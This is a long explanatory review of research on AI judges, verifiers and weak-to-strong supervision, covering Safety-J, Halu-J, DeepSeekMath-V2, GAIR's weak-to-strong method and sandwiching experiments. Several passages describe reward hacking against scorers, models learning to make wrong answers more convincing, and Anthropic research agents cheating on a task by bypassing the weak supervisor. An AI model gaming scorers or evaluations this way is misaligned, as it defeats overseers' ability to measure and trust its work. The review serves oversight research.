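About 80% of these answers are safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would score less than four points below the best accuracy. Even YuFeng-XGuard missed more than a third of the unsafe answers. Qwen3Guard can also label an answer as disputed, which counts as safe in the table. Counting disputed answers as unsafe raises the share of unsafe answers Qwen3Guard catches to 60.2%, but it then flags 14.9% of the safe answers.

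In one type of request, the user asks for an acrostic in which the first characters of the lines spell out a harmful phrase. The seven judges each caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe answers. The researchers suggest that spreading the phrase over several lines breaks up the wording that judges normally react to, though they didn't test this explanation.

They also report that the judges disagreed with the reference labels much more often on disguised queries than on plain ones. Part of that increase reflects the higher share of unsafe answers, which was 20% for disguised queries and only about 2% for plain ones. The judge that labels every answer "safe" would disagree about ten times as often on disguised queries without being any worse at judging them.

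Some of the judges' errors are differences in policy. In one case, a user asks a model to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers, and the model translates it faithfully. YuFeng-XGuard labelled the answer safe, a label many people would accept, but the benchmark counts it as unsafe because the translation repeats a harmful message without a warning.

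Safety-J was not among the seven judges, and its 84.1% isn't comparable with these accuracies. In four of its five test sets, always choosing the more common label would score only 52–57%.

### A verdict written before its reasons

Safety-J writes its label before its critique. A language model generates each token from only the text before it, so the critique can't influence the label. The critique usually argues for the label, even when the label is wrong. It therefore isn't a record of how Safety-J decided, though it may still be true and useful.

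Liu and colleagues chose this order because the other one lowered accuracy. They trained three variants of the first version:

| What the model learned to write | BeaverTails | DiaSafety | Jade | Flames | WildSafety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, then critique | 84.3 | 70.1 | 98.5 | 68.0 | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| Critique, then label | 84.1 | 63.9 | 97.7 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 80.6 |
| Label only | 83.0 | 66.7 | 98.1 | 64.3 | 90.1 | 80.4 |

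Most of the loss from writing the critique before the label comes from DiaSafety. The authors believe the model's attention mechanism captures the important information better when the label comes first, but they do not test this. Another possible explanation is that the models that wrote the training critiques already knew the label and often stated it in the opening sentence. A judge that imitates such a critique has to guess the label before analysing anything, then argue for its guess. Training critiques that worked towards a conclusion might have given a different result.

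Training on critiques made Safety-J's labels more accurate, even though it writes each critique after the label. The version trained on labels alone was 2.2 points less accurate, whereas Auto-J had not improved from learning explanations. Critiques probably helped because they contain more information about an exchange than a one-word label does, and learning to predict them changes the same parameters that choose the label. A user can therefore stop Safety-J after the label, without generating the critique, and still benefit from the training.

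### Halu-J and its use of evidence

GAIR released another critique-writing judge in the same month, and this one reasons before giving its verdict. *Halu-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. It takes a claim and several passages of evidence, sorts the passages into irrelevant, partly relevant and highly relevant, discusses them in that order, and then labels the claim true, false or neutral.

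To train and test Halu-J, which they built from Mistral-7B, the researchers took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, each with one passage that shows whether the claim is true. They added two unrelated passages from the dataset, four that GPT-4-Turbo wrote on the same subject but that leave the claim undecided, and up to two misleading ones, also by GPT-4-Turbo. One claim is that the Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea. Mistral-7B wrote that the two seas are close but still labelled the claim true. Halu-J found the passage that describes how the seas are connected and labelled the claim false.

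Halu-J judged 91% of 1,238 such test claims correctly, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 78% for Mistral-7B. Halu-J had an advantage because it had trained on 2,663 examples made in the same way. With a single passage of evidence, it beat GPT-4o by two points on FEVER but trailed it on the other four test sets, by up to 16 points.

Halu-J's preference training used verdicts instead of critique scores. The model answered each of 709 training questions 30 times, and the researchers paired an answer with the right verdict with one with the wrong verdict. Each example therefore contained a real choice, which Safety-J's procedure lacked, but a poor critique that reached the right verdict by luck could still be preferred. Accuracy rose from 90% to 91%. GPT-4-Turbo's average score for the critiques, on a scale of 1 to 100, rose from 82.6 to 83.9, while GPT-4o's critiques averaged 85.9. GPT-4-Turbo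 was given the verdict as well as the reasoning, so some of that rise may reflect more correct verdicts.

Halu-J's written reasoning was less reliable than its verdicts. It labelled 91% of the claims correctly but put only 68% of the passages in the right category. GPT-4o put 61% of the passages in the right category.

### Checking whether reported faults are real

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later combined a reward for the verdict with a reward for the critique. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier, a model that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts had scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's, the reward is

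R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can still earn this reward with invented faults, so the researchers had experts rate its analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It rates an analysis 0 if every reported fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, or the analysis reports none, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis has other errors, such as a score that doesn't fit the faults it lists. The verifier's new reward is a product:

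R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout. For a proof that the experts scored 0, the formula works out as follows:

| Verifier's analysis, in the right format | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, all reported faults real | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, some faults real and some invented | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, all faults invented | 1 | 0 | 0 |
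| Score 1, no faults reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why both parts are necessary. The meta-verifier doesn't check for faults that the verifier missed, and it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. It therefore measures something like MetaCritique's precision. The experts' score partly replaces recall, because a verifier that overlooks a fatal flaw will usually give too high a score. This removes the need for a reference critique, so the verifier isn't pushed to cover every point that another model would have made. But a verifier can still get full marks by reporting one real fault that justifies the score, even if it misses several others.

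With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but an expert would not.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses them. When the output has the right format, the reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. The reward for a worthless proof is therefore 0.24 if the self-assessment rates it as worthless and gives accurate reasons, and zero if the self-assessment rates it as perfect.

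As the proofs improved, finding their faults by hand took longer, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported faults are real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults in any analysis, the proof gets a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. The researchers write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures. A flawed proof would enter the training data as correct if the verifier missed its flaws every time.

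Human marking gives firmer evidence of success. Experts judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The verifier must have been useful for the system to score this well. How much the meta-verifier contributed is unknown, because the team didn't train a proof writer without it.

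### When the scorer becomes the target

Any scorer has flaws, and training a model on its scores tends to exploit them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual pattern, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in 2023. The model's score and its real quality rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the gap between score and quality grows predictably with the strength of the training, and evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to exploit.

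Training against a judge that has no reference answer is particularly risky. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a model can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that math judges without special training were easy to exploit when they supplied the reinforcement learning reward.

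A critic trained on a claim-based score could exploit it without understanding the exchange any better. It could restate the reply, add safe remarks that are true of almost any reply, or list every standard danger to increase the chance of covering the reference. The fifth version's longer critiques are consistent with both this kind of exploitation and a critic that had learned to explain more, and the score can't be used to tell which occurred.

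Safety-J probably learned to exploit its scorer's errors only slightly, if at all. It had only three rounds of preference training, with small updates, and Qwen-72B-Chat's scores were used only to decide which version's critiques to prefer. Reinforcement learning with a score for every critique would have given it many more chances to learn to exploit those errors.

Safety-J's developers had held-out examples, a common guard against overfitting, but Qwen-72B-Chat wrote the Chinese training critiques, chose between versions and scored the final test. That test therefore has the same weakness as the Auto-J tests that GPT-4 marked. The textbook recommends held-out human judgments, and a small study might be enough for Safety-J. People could compare critiques of similar length from the second and fifth versions, without knowing which version wrote each. If they preferred the fifth version's critiques,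 preference training would have taught Safety-J something besides writing longer ones.

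## Weaker models supervising stronger ones on reasoning problems

Auto-J and Safety-J learned from more capable models, which isn't an option for a model more capable than every available teacher. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether a strong model can improve at mathematics with help only from a weaker one and without an answer key. They adapted an experiment OpenAI had published seven months earlier.

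### OpenAI's experiment and the performance gap

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered a future in which people must supervise models that outperform them, such as one that writes a million lines of code nobody can fully check. They had no such model to study, so a small model took the part of the human supervisor and a large one the part of the future system. The experiment had three steps:

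1. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model on those labels. The result is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

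PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% after training on correct labels and 70% after training on the small model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

The researchers expected better than that because a large model has learned a great deal from pretraining, so the supervisor may only need to show it which task to do. They tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer.

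Large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student got larger. On the preference task it was usually about 10%. That result matters most for current practice because developers train chatbots on such preferences. The authors conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

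The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. To counter this, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

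Burns and colleagues also tried prompting the large model with five examples labeled by the weak model, without training it. For the largest models, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning with the confidence term usually beat both.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that its setup may make the problem look too easy. Much of the pretraining text was written by people who could do these tasks, so the large model had probably seen similar questions answered well. A future model's superhuman abilities might be harder to bring out. That model may also be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

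### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

The confidence term was designed for tasks with a fixed set of labels and doesn't carry over directly to written solutions to mathematical problems. Yang and colleagues wanted a method that would work for such solutions.

The researchers ran their main tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the harder MATH set. They split each set's training problems into two halves, adding similar problems to GSM8K until each half had 7,000. They trained a weak model on the first half, with correct solutions, and gave the strong model, Llama2-70b, only the questions from the second half. The weak models were Gemma-2b from Google, Llama2-7b from Meta and Mistral-7b from the French company Mistral.

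The simplest approach is full weak fine-tuning, in which the weak model solves all the problems in the second half and the strong model trains on those solutions. In the first stage of GAIR's method, the strong model reads four random problems with the weak model's solutions, which may be wrong, and then solves the problems in the second half itself. The researchers keep a problem only if the two models reach the same final answer. They then fine-tune three copies of the strong model, one on the weak model's solutions to these problems, one on the strong model's own, and one on both.

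The researchers did this twice on GSM8K. In the second round, they had the copy trained on weak solutions and the copy trained on strong ones each solve all the problems again, and kept the answers on which the two agreed.

In the problem about John's roommates, the weak model's solution ignored the word "twice" and gave 15 instead of 25. If the strong model, Llama2-70b, answers 25 in the first stage, the problem is left out of the training data because the two answers differ, even though 25 is correct. If Llama2-70b makes the same mistake and answers 15, both wrong solutions enter the training data.

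The filter keeps a correct solution only if the weak model also reaches the right answer, so it removes the problems that only the strong model can solve. The remaining problems are mostly easy, but the second stage brings back many of the harder ones.

### Learning from the weak model's mistakes

In the second stage, the copy trained on both kinds of solution first writes 10 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. If at least six reach the same final answer, the researchers treat that answer as correct. Otherwise they discard the problem.

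They then build a pair of solutions for preference optimization, one of which is always the weak model's. If the weak model's answer matches the strong model's usual answer, its solution is the chosen one, and one of the strong model's minority solutions is the rejected one. If the answers differ, the weak model's solution is the rejected one, and the chosen one comes from the strong model's majority.

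In the roommates problem, suppose eight of the 10 solutions end in 25. The paper shows two correct ones. One calculates 2 × 10 = 20, then 20 + 5 = 25, while the other uses x for the number of Bob's roommates and evaluates 2x + 5. Either can be the chosen solution, and the weak model's "10 + 5 = 15" is the rejected one. Training on this pair makes the strong model less likely to skip the word "twice". But if eight of the 10 had ended in 15, the weak model's mistake would have become the chosen solution.

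The second stage starts from the copy trained on both the weak and the strong model's solutions, though it is not always the most accurate one. Its solutions are more varied, and a model that gives nearly the same solution every time supplies few mistakes to learn from. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, this copy solved 56.03% of the GSM8K test problems, while the copy trained only on the strong model's solutions solved 60.12%. But when each model had 10 attempts per problem, the first got at least one right on 85% of problems and the second on 80%. In a similar comparison with Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the less varied copy gave nearly the same solution every time on more than 36% of the problems.

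### Results on grade-school problems

Yang and colleagues report accuracies and PGR values but don't give the strong ceiling as a number. Their figures imply a ceiling of about 71.95% for GSM8K. The table shows the PGR in parentheses after the accuracy, and the second-stage PGR values are calculated from that ceiling.

| GSM8K accuracy of | Gemma-2b as supervisor | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
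| The weak model | 25.17 | 33.81 | 59.51 |
| Full weak fine-tuning | 29.04 (8%) | 42.38 (22%) | 61.33 (15%) |
| Best model after stage one | 60.12 (75%) | 63.76 (79%) | 68.39 (71%) |
| Model that entered stage two | 56.03 (66%) | 62.62 (76%) | 68.39 (71%) |
| Stage two with DPO | 64.52 (84%) | 66.19 (85%) | 70.96 (92%) |
| Stage two with ORPO | 63.91 (83%) | 68.16 (90%) | 72.18 (102%) |

ORPO is a variant of preference optimization that adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solution. Both DPO and ORPO improved the model with all three supervisors. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, DPO raised accuracy by 8.49 points, or 112 of the 1,319 test problems, far more than chance would explain.

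The last PGR is above 100% because the "ceiling" is just the accuracy Llama2-70b reached after one kind of training on correct solutions, and another kind of training can exceed it. Here the model beat the ceiling by only three problems.

PGR can also mislead when supervisors differ in strength. As a supervisor, Mistral-7b produced a better model after stage one than Llama2-7b (68.39% against 63.76%), but its PGR was lower because its own performance was already so close to the ceiling. Yang and colleagues found the differences in PGR between supervisors uninformative and used plain accuracy in their main results.

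### How much comes from the prompt

Full weak fine-tuning is a low bar. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, Llama2-70b solved 56.48% of the problems when it merely had four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt. The best model after stage one solved 60.12%, a gain of 31 points over full weak fine-tuning, and prompting alone accounts for 27 of them. The remaining gains were much smaller:

| What Llama2-70b received | GSM8K accuracy |
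|---|---|
| Training on all of Gemma-2b's solutions | 29.04 |
| Four of Gemma-2b's solutions in the prompt, no training | 56.48 |
| Training on all the solutions it wrote with that prompt | 58.61 |
| Training only on those whose answers matched Gemma-2b's | 59.21 |
| A second round | 60.12 |

Training Llama2-70b on a filtered set of its own solutions gained 0.60 points, or eight problems, more than training it on all of them. The filter added more with the other supervisors, 2.57 points with Llama2-7b and 3.11 with Mistral-7b. The model that entered the second stage was slightly less accurate than Llama2-70b with the prompt alone.

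Better examples raised accuracy more than the filter did. With a more carefully selected set, still supervised by Gemma-2b, prompting alone reached 64.06%. The full two-stage method, which had used the original examples, reached 64.52%, a difference of six problems. Much of the effort in both stages therefore went into recovering ability that a better prompt could have revealed. Yang and colleagues consider it hard to choose good examples without an answer key, and they leave that problem unsolved.

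Without examples, Llama2-70b solved only 18.35% of the problems even when told to think step by step, fewer than the fine-tuned Gemma-2b. Four examples can hardly have taught it arithmetic, but they probably showed it what kind of answer to write, which a person could have done in a few minutes. The paper doesn't report how Llama2-70b does with four correct solutions written by people, so readers can't tell whether the weak model's examples were better or worse than those.

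The supervisor's errors explain only part of the failure of full weak fine-tuning, though Yang and colleagues present them as the cause. When they used the answer key to keep only Gemma's solutions with correct answers, Llama2-70b reached 46.40% after training on them. That is 17 points better than after training on all of Gemma's solutions, but 10 points worse than the untrained model with the prompt. Training on Gemma's solutions therefore lowered Llama2-70b's accuracy even when their answers were correct.

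Another comparison supports this. For each problem left after the filter, the researchers had one solution from each model, both with the same final answer. Training on Llama2-70b's solutions gave 59.21%, and training on Gemma's gave 42.91%. GPT-4o checked up to 1,000 solutions from each model and found flawless reasoning in 73.8% and 73.1% of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to its own way of writing. The gap in training results was smaller with Llama2-7b as the supervisor and disappeared with Mistral-7b.

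### Errors that both models make

As with the filter on Auto-J's training pairs, agreement is evidence of correctness. It is stronger evidence in mathematics because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the weak model is right with probability a and the strong one with probability b, their errors are independent, and s is the chance that two wrong answers coincide. The share of correct answers among those that survive the filter is then

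ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)s)

For Gemma-2b and the prompted Llama2-70b, a is about 0.25 and b about 0.56. If s is 0.06, the share of surviving answers that are right is 0.14/0.16, or 88%, which matches the share Yang and colleagues measured. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always coincide, so s is 1 and the share falls to 30%. The share can also fall when both models tend to misread a problem in the same way. If this raised s to 0.3, 59% of the surviving answers would be right.

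At the measured 88% accuracy, about one in eight training solutions had a wrong answer. GPT-4o found faulty reasoning in about 26% of the training solutions, so at least 14% must have reached the right answer through a faulty step. The filter was much less reliable on MATH, where only 46% of the answers that Llama2-70b and Llama2-7b agreed on were correct. The two models come from the same family and learned from similar data, which may make shared errors more common, but both were also bad at these problems.

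A weak supervisor is more useful if it has knowledge the strong model lacks. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% if each gets right some of what the other gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar supervisor and student were before training, in 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, to test whether similarity predicts the gain from weak-to-strong training. GAIR's filter also depends on differences between the models, because their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes.

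The vote among 10 solutions in the second stage doesn't solve this problem. All 10 come from the same model, so a systematic misreading can easily get six votes.

### What the weak model contributes

In the second stage, the strong model's vote alone determines which answer counts as correct. The weak supervisor Gemma-2b was right on only about a quarter of the test problems, so its solution was probably the rejected one in most pairs, and it mainly supplied plausible mistakes.

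With Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the strong model improved only when the pairs included the weak model's solutions. DPO on those pairs raised its accuracy from 62.62% to 66.19%. When Yang and colleagues took both solutions in each pair from the strong model instead, one from the majority and one from the minority, accuracy fell to 62.40%.

They argue that pairs made only from the strong model's solutions teach it to prefer the answers it already gives most often. The weak model's mistakes give it new errors to learn from. A strong model that reads "twice" correctly eight times out of ten may seldom make the error in "10 + 5 = 15", but it can still learn from seeing that error rejected.

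The experiment only partly resolves the suspicion. It was one comparison with one supervisor, and it shows that solutions from another source help, but not that the source must be a supervisor. Wrong solutions written deliberately by the strong model, or by an unrelated small model with no training in mathematics, might have worked as well.

### Harder problems

On MATH, the two variants of preference optimization had opposite effects. The ceiling was about 17.8%. Two of the weak models' scores again come from the paper's PGR values.

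| MATH accuracy of | Gemma-2b as supervisor | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak model | 11.6 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| Model that entered stage two | 14.2 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Stage two with DPO | 11.6 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Stage two with ORPO | 16.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, erasing all of the strong model's gains over Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b. ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers who found that DPO hurt performance on MATH and attributed this to its lack of regularization, a constraint that keeps training from changing a model too much.

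The test had only 500 problems, so ORPO's gains amount to five, nine and 11 more correct answers. None of these gains would be convincing alone, but the evidence is stronger because all three comparisons favor ORPO. The researchers tried three values of a setting in ORPO, and their list of datasets includes no validation set for choosing among them. If they chose by test score, the reported gains are slightly too high.

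On MATH, too, the first stage needed extra training data. With Gemma-2b, the two models agreed on only 448 of 6,000 problems, too few to train on effectively, so the researchers added randomly chosen problems on which the models disagreed. They did the same with Mistral-7b. In these runs, less than half of the training data was selected by agreement between the models, the method's defining criterion.

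The paper's boldest claim is that the final model beat the strong ceiling on the two hardest levels of MATH, which make up 262 of the 500 test problems. The paper presents this as evidence that learning from mistakes can be better than learning from correct solutions alone. The ceiling model solved only 89 problems across all levels, so the lead is probably only a few problems.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to test a newer model in a setting closer to the future they had in mind. In preliminary runs, Llama3-70b already did about as well as it could on GSM8K and MATH with examples in its prompt, and training added little or made it worse. They therefore used OlympicArena, GAIR's collection of competition problems from several sciences. They chose Llama3-8b-instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, as the supervisor.

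| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct, the weak model | 11.82% | 37 |
| Llama3-70b with weak examples in the prompt | 8.63% | 27 |
| Full weak fine-tuning | 12.46% | 39 |
| Model that entered stage two | 11.82% | 37 |
| After stage two | 15.65% | 49 |

Here, Llama3-70b did worse when prompted with the examples than its supervisor did alone, so prompting did not reveal a hidden ability. The final model beat full weak fine-tuning by 10 answers. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. This is too little evidence to support the paper's claim that the result demonstrates the method's robustness. The result does show that the method did no visible harm on hard problems, while other steps in the same experiment did.

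### Teachers that write out their reasoning

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) got larger gains from teachers that had learned to reason at length. They took small Qwen2.5 models that others had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, had them solve MATH problems, and fine-tuned larger Qwen models on the solutions. They describe GAIR's method as earlier work on the same question but don't include it in their main comparison.

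They tried three training sets: all the teacher's solutions, only those with correct answers, and only those with wrong answers. The table gives MATH accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter student and two teachers.

| | Teacher with 0.5 billion parameters | Teacher with 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher alone | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| The student before training | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Student trained on all solutions | 52.0 | 71.2 |
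| Student trained on correct solutions | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Student trained on wrong solutions | | 70.2 |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 80.2 |

According to the abstract, weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from the 79.0 in the right-hand column. The researchers needed the answer key to select the correct solutions, which a true weak-to-strong setting rules out. Without the key, the student recovered a little over half of the gain.

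The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher was also weak mainly in size, since its accuracy was almost the same as the untrained student's. The smallest teacher was clearly weaker, and training on all its solutions lowered the student's accuracy by eight points. This resembles GAIR's result with full weak fine-tuning, but it comes from a separate team using newer models. The same student also got worse on two sets of competition problems but improved from 13.6% to 26.8% on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems.

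Most surprisingly, a student trained only on solutions with wrong answers still improved by 10 points, about as much as one trained on all the solutions. In an example from the paper, the teacher set up a problem properly but made numerical errors, and the student copied the structure and got the numbers right.

This fits the evidence from Gemma-2b, whose correct solutions were poor training material. In both studies, how a solution was written mattered a great deal. Yuan and colleagues found that a student learned more from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which had been through reinforcement learning, than from a 32-billion-parameter model that had not (71.2% against 67.2%). Their method took 1/25 of the training time of reinforcement learning on the student, not counting the reinforcement learning already done on the teacher.

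### When the supervisor turns out to be unnecessary

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic later faced the same question about the weak model's contribution in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods of weak-to-strong training. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The main test was predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Two other tests involved judging correctness, one for mathematical solutions and one for programs.

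Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

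The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them cheated. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry.

GAIR's second stage uses nearly the same rule to decide which answer is correct. The rule can be legitimate in GAIR's study and cheating in Anthropic's because the teams had different goals. Yang and colleagues wanted a stronger model to improve at mathematics without an answer key, and taking a vote among its own solutions is a sensible way to do that. Anthropic wanted to learn how a supervisor can guide a more capable model, which a method that ignores the supervisor can't show. If the strong model would have reached the same accuracy alone, a high PGR on GSM8K is poor evidence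 about supervision.

Voting also works only when answers can be counted, as the final answers to the roommates problem can. Two good essays or two safe plans may have no final answers to count.

The Claude agents' methods may not transfer well either. Wen and colleagues applied one of the best to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and relies on the strong model's own predictions where the labels look unreliable. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's predictions poorly by asking only for a one-token choice, and they don't regard the result as a basic limit of the approach.

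### What the strong model already knows

Burns and colleagues proposed that weak supervision brings out knowledge the strong model already has. Theorists have since tried to explain how this might happen. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, analyses a small network trained for one task and a larger one that learns from the small network's outputs. Both networks have two layers and are far simpler than a language model.

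*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about reasoning. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models under three conditions: very few problems, partly wrong answer keys, and rewards that came from the models' own outputs. On mathematics and science, Qwen models improved under all three conditions and Llama models mostly did not. With only eight mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 29.7 points on a standard test before its training reward levelled off, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10.8.

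The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining. This Qwen model's pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and Qwen models did much worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in such text. The Llama models got high rewards faster, but often through steps that didn't support their answers, a sign of memorization. When at least half of the answer key was wrong, a Llama model did worse on mathematics, even though its training reward rose almost as it did with a correct key.

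A base Llama model that had failed in all three settings succeeded after the researchers gave it more mathematical pretraining and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't work. This agrees with the earlier finding that a teacher's explicit reasoning can matter more than its accuracy.

This makes GAIR's results on MATH less surprising. More than half of the answers that passed the filter with Llama2-7b were wrong, and the strong model was also a Llama model with limited mathematical training. The comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues used fine-tuning and much larger models.

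Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as correct ones. Gains that follow supervision therefore may not all come from the supervisor. A good control for GAIR's method would put random or deliberately wrong solutions in the prompt and the preference pairs, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

### Other ways to use a weak model

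Some newer methods keep GAIR's idea of selecting weak answers but use a different test. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether its label is correct. The strong model then trains only on the labels that pass. The paper reports that this matched, and sometimes beat, training on correct labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, with further gains when each new model supervises the next. Because the test uses the weak model's internal activity, it could keep a correct label that differs from the strong model's answer, which GAIR's filter would always discard. But the predictor has to be trained to recognize correct labels, presumably on problems with known answers.

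*DC-W2S* (2026) seeks a reliable subset of weak labels for individual reasoning steps in biology, to train a process reward model. Yang and colleagues at GAIR write that supervising steps had brought only limited gains in their early experiments because the weak model's steps contained too many errors.

Other methods don't copy the weak model's solutions. *Allspark* (2026) lists GAIR's work among the methods that fine-tune a strong model on selected weak reasoning, and notes that recent methods often transfer only the change that training made in the weak model. Suppose training made a small model twice as likely to begin the roommates problem by doubling Bob's number, though it still gets the sum wrong. Such a method would make the strong model more likely to double the number too, without teaching it the wrong sum. This could avoid much of the damage that Gemma's solutions did to Llama2-70b.

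*Woodpecker Distillation* (2026) uses the weak model to find faults in the strong model's reasoning. It alters a step and checks whether the rest of the solution then leads to the correct answer. If it does, the original step was probably where the reasoning went wrong. The weak model doesn't need to solve the problem, but the method requires the correct answer.

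## How this work relates to scalable oversight research elsewhere

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor stays weak and the stronger model learns from its poor labels. Other scalable oversight research uses models to improve the supervisor's judgment. Teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere have given people a chatbot to question, critiques to read or a debate to follow, then measured whether they judged answers more accurately. GAIR's judge models write similar critiques, but people mostly aren't involved in the judging.

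### People who know less than the model

In 2022, no AI system outperformed people at everything, so researchers needed a substitute to practise overseeing. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check how well they did only at the end.

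Anthropic ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialist exam questions from the MMLU test. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
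|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, using the best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, even though the model was often wrong. People learned to test the model. Some asked it about each answer option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether its answers were consistent. Others asked it for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

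Bowman and colleagues found that participants' combined vote was right only 81% of the time on the MMLU questions where it was most confident, at 99%. They report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

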